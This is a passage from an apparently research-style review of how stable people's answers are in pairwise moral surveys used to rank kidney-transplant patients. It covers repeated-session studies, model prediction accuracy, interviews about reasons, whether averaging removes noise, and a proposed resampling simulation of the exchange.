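Boerstler and colleagues conclude that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation should not rest on surveys that ask each question once. They accept that a single session may be enough when preferences are clear. They also point out that someone who changes an answer may be following a consistent principle. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims has no reason to choose the same one every time.

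The original Duke survey described patients more simply, so its respondents may have been more consistent. But its six most divisive pairs split respondents about as evenly as the pairs on which people answered inconsistently in the later study.

### A larger study of why answers change

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the design with more people and up to five sessions. They analysed the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions, out of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks. The patients differed on up to eight attributes, and each session included six repeated pairs, each shown twice.

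People departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often on the pairs with the fewest trade-offs. These rates understate inconsistency because the researchers identify each person's usual choice from the same answers. Each person saw a repeated pair six to ten times, so someone choosing by coin toss would depart from their more common choice only about 34% to 38% of the time. A rate of 20% is more than half of what random choice would produce.

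This time the researchers estimated each person's weights without using the repeated pairs, and people were again less consistent when the patients' scores were close. The link between close scores and inconsistency is therefore not just a result of how Boerstler and colleagues fitted their weights.

About half of the participants gave fairly stable answers and tended to rely on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. Another 55 changed their answers often, but their fitted models stayed much the same, which looks like noise around a steady view. The remaining 153 were inconsistent in both their answers and their fitted models, and kept shifting weight from one attribute to another. Models fitted to one of their sessions usually became less accurate over time.

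An exchange would need to know why people's answers changed before deciding which answers to use. Later answers are better evidence of people's values if they simplified their decisions because they had worked out what matters to them, but earlier answers are better if they simplified because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot distinguish these cases from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

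### What accurate predictions leave open

Sheraz and colleagues used data from Duke's repeated surveys to see how well machine learning could predict people's choices. Three standard methods correctly predicted 86% to 92% of the answers held back for testing. The researchers then added each participant's consistency on repeated pairs to a model of the whole group, with results they call "somewhat mixed". Accuracy rose slightly in four of six tests and fell in two, and no change exceeded 0.7 percentage points.

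Easy pairs can account for much of an accuracy of about 90%, so that figure doesn't necessarily show that people have settled values. If 70% of pairs are easy and a model predicts 99% of those answers correctly, it can reach 90% overall by getting only 70% of the hard pairs right, compared with 50% for random guessing. The order in the middle of the Duke ranking depends on the hard pairs.

A model can predict biased answers as accurately as considered ones. If a survey's wording leads most people to favour the younger patient, a model fitted to some of their answers will predict the rest accurately. Testing the model on answers to the same survey won't show whether people would choose differently if the wording changed.

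Models that assume very different ways of deciding can also be about equally accurate. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* compared several models on Boerstler's data. One added up weighted attributes, another treated a decision as evidence building up to a threshold, and a third learned a separate rule for each attribute. All three predicted about 88% to 90% of answers.

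The rule-based model suggested that one participant cared about whether a patient had any dependents, but much less about how many. Extra years of life mattered to this person only if the patient had no dependents. A weighted sum predicted the same person's answers almost as well, at 76% compared with 78%, but captured neither rule.

### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about their reasons. Participants imagined being on a hospital committee writing rules for kidney allocation. They discussed which facts about a patient should count and then talked through three choices between patients. Two of these choices came from Boerstler's divisive pairs, and the participants split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other.

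Some people reasoned in a way that resembles a weighted sum, giving each patient points and choosing the higher total. Many said that assigning weights best described their approach, although they could say only which attributes mattered more, without giving exact weights. Others departed from a fixed weighted sum in several ways:

- Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed an attribute. Some treated one dependent and two dependents as equivalent, for example.
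- Several ignored small differences. One disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time and decided on expected years of life.
- Some let one attribute change the importance of another, such as by counting dependents only if they were young.
- When a choice was difficult, some people decided on a single attribute and set the others aside.

These findings are less of a problem for the original Duke scores than for a model with many levels of each attribute. Thresholds make no difference when an attribute has only two values. The direct scores also allow attributes to interact, because each profile has its own score. But a single score per profile cannot represent someone who weighs drinking differently depending on who the other patient is.

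Four of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their decisions. One first said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Two others changed their minds about dependents when the interviewers asked for their reasons. A survey that records only choices would not show these changes.

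People also had different reasons for considering the same attribute. Some thought past drinking mattered because it might show whether a patient would look after the new kidney. Others wanted to hold patients responsible for having drunk. Duke respondents who chose the light drinker could have had either reason. Evidence that a patient had stopped drinking would address the first concern but not the second, so people who gave the same survey answer might disagree about that patient.

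### Whether averaging solves the problem

An exchange that combines many people's answers does not need any one person's answers to be stable. It can also limit the damage from a wrong ranking by using the scores only to break ties. Boerstler and colleagues note that averaging could even out individual changes, but they did not test whether combined answers are stable.

Averaging across respondents cancels out most random changes in their answers. In the original survey, 62% of respondents chose profile 2 over profile 5. If each respondent departed from their usual choice 14% of the time, independently of the others, the percentage would typically move by about two points in either direction, far too little to reverse the majority.

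The scores rank profiles by how often respondents chose them overall. The closest pairs are profiles 2 and 5 and profiles 4 and 7, each about seven percentage points apart. Assuming that everyone chose the better patient when one had every advantage, the typical chance error in each gap would be about 2.5 points even if respondents had been as divided as possible over the trade-offs. A new sample of 289 people from the same population would therefore rarely reverse the order of either pair.

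Boerstler and colleagues are more doubtful, arguing that because individuals change their answers, it is hard to be certain which patient people prefer in the pair that split 52.9% to 47.1%. But the small sample is a bigger problem for that pair. With 52 participants, the choice of who took part could easily shift the split by seven points, even if nobody changed an answer.

#### Influences that everyone shares

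Averaging does not help when something pushes many respondents in the same direction. A larger sample only estimates the biased result more precisely.

Profile 2 won about 144 more comparisons than profile 5 in the original survey. Profile 5 would move ahead if a different description of the patients' drinking led about 30 of the 289 respondents to switch from the heavy drinker to the light drinker in the six most divisive pairs. Each person who switched would reduce profile 2's lead by five, with two from the direct comparison between the profiles and one from each of three comparisons with other patients, so 30 people would reduce it by 150. The same switches would also put profile 7 above profile 4. A shift among one in ten respondents could therefore reverse the order of two pairs of profiles that random changes would hardly ever reverse.

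Nobody knows whether a new description would have this much effect. Boerstler and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chan and others in which people's judgments about kidneys varied with the kind of feedback they received and its source. The description of a waiting list in the Duke questionnaires also influenced every respondent.

Forcing people to choose may create another shared bias. Flanigan and Si (2026) argue in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that people can hold several strong priorities that conflict, and that a forced choice hides their indecision. If undecided people choose at random, their answers pull the result towards an even split. But if most of them fall back on the same rule, such as choosing the younger patient, the survey will record a preference that they may not hold.

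Flanigan and Si found in simulations that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. According to Sheraz and colleagues, a prototype of Duke's repeated survey included an option to flip a coin, but the researchers did not use it.

Respondents also cannot express some views by choosing between two patients. For example, a respondent might want older patients as a group to receive a fair share of kidneys. Whether the next kidney should go to a 70-year-old would then depend on who had received the earlier ones, which respondents aren't told.

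#### Limiting the scores to ties

If the eight profiles are equally common, wrongly reversing two neighbours in the middle of the ranking, such as profiles 2 and 5, would change the winner in about 3% of ties between two patients and 8% of ties among five. These changes would all favour one profile at the other's expense, and they would mainly affect underdemanded pairs.

### A simulation that would measure the effect

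Researchers could test how much errors in the ranking affect patients by following these steps:

1. Draw 289 respondents at random from the original 289, allowing repeats, and keep each person's 28 answers together.
2. Fit new Bradley-Terry scores to their answers.
3. Simulate five years of matching with the new scores, using the same sequence of arriving pairs each time.
4. Record the match rate for each profile.
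5. Repeat the process several hundred times and report how far each profile's match rate moves.

The original answers already contain random variation, so there is no need to add more. The match rates would probably move very little, since the order of the scores would rarely change. The result would be less stable if the exchange followed direct majorities instead, because about one in five new samples would reverse the narrow majority for profile 4 over profile 5.

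Measuring shared influences would require new data. Researchers could randomly assign people to different versions of the survey. One might describe a kidney exchange instead of a waiting list, another might describe drinking differently, and a third might let people say they have no preference. Some respondents could answer again several months later. Researchers would then fit a set of scores to each version and simulate the matching with each set. If a profile's match rate differed more between versions than between random samples, the survey's design would be influencing who gets a kidney.

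None of these groups' stability studies reports rerunning a kidney exchange with resampled or changed survey answers. Freedman's method of sampling weights comes close, but she did not test how different answers would change the distribution she sampled from.

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who gave noisy answers or changed their preferences partway through a survey. They tested software that chooses each question based on earlier answers, as in the heart transplant survey. When preferences changed drastically and patients had many attributes, this approach did no better than asking questions at random, and sometimes worse. The simulations measured how well the software learned people's preferences but did not use those preferences to match patients.
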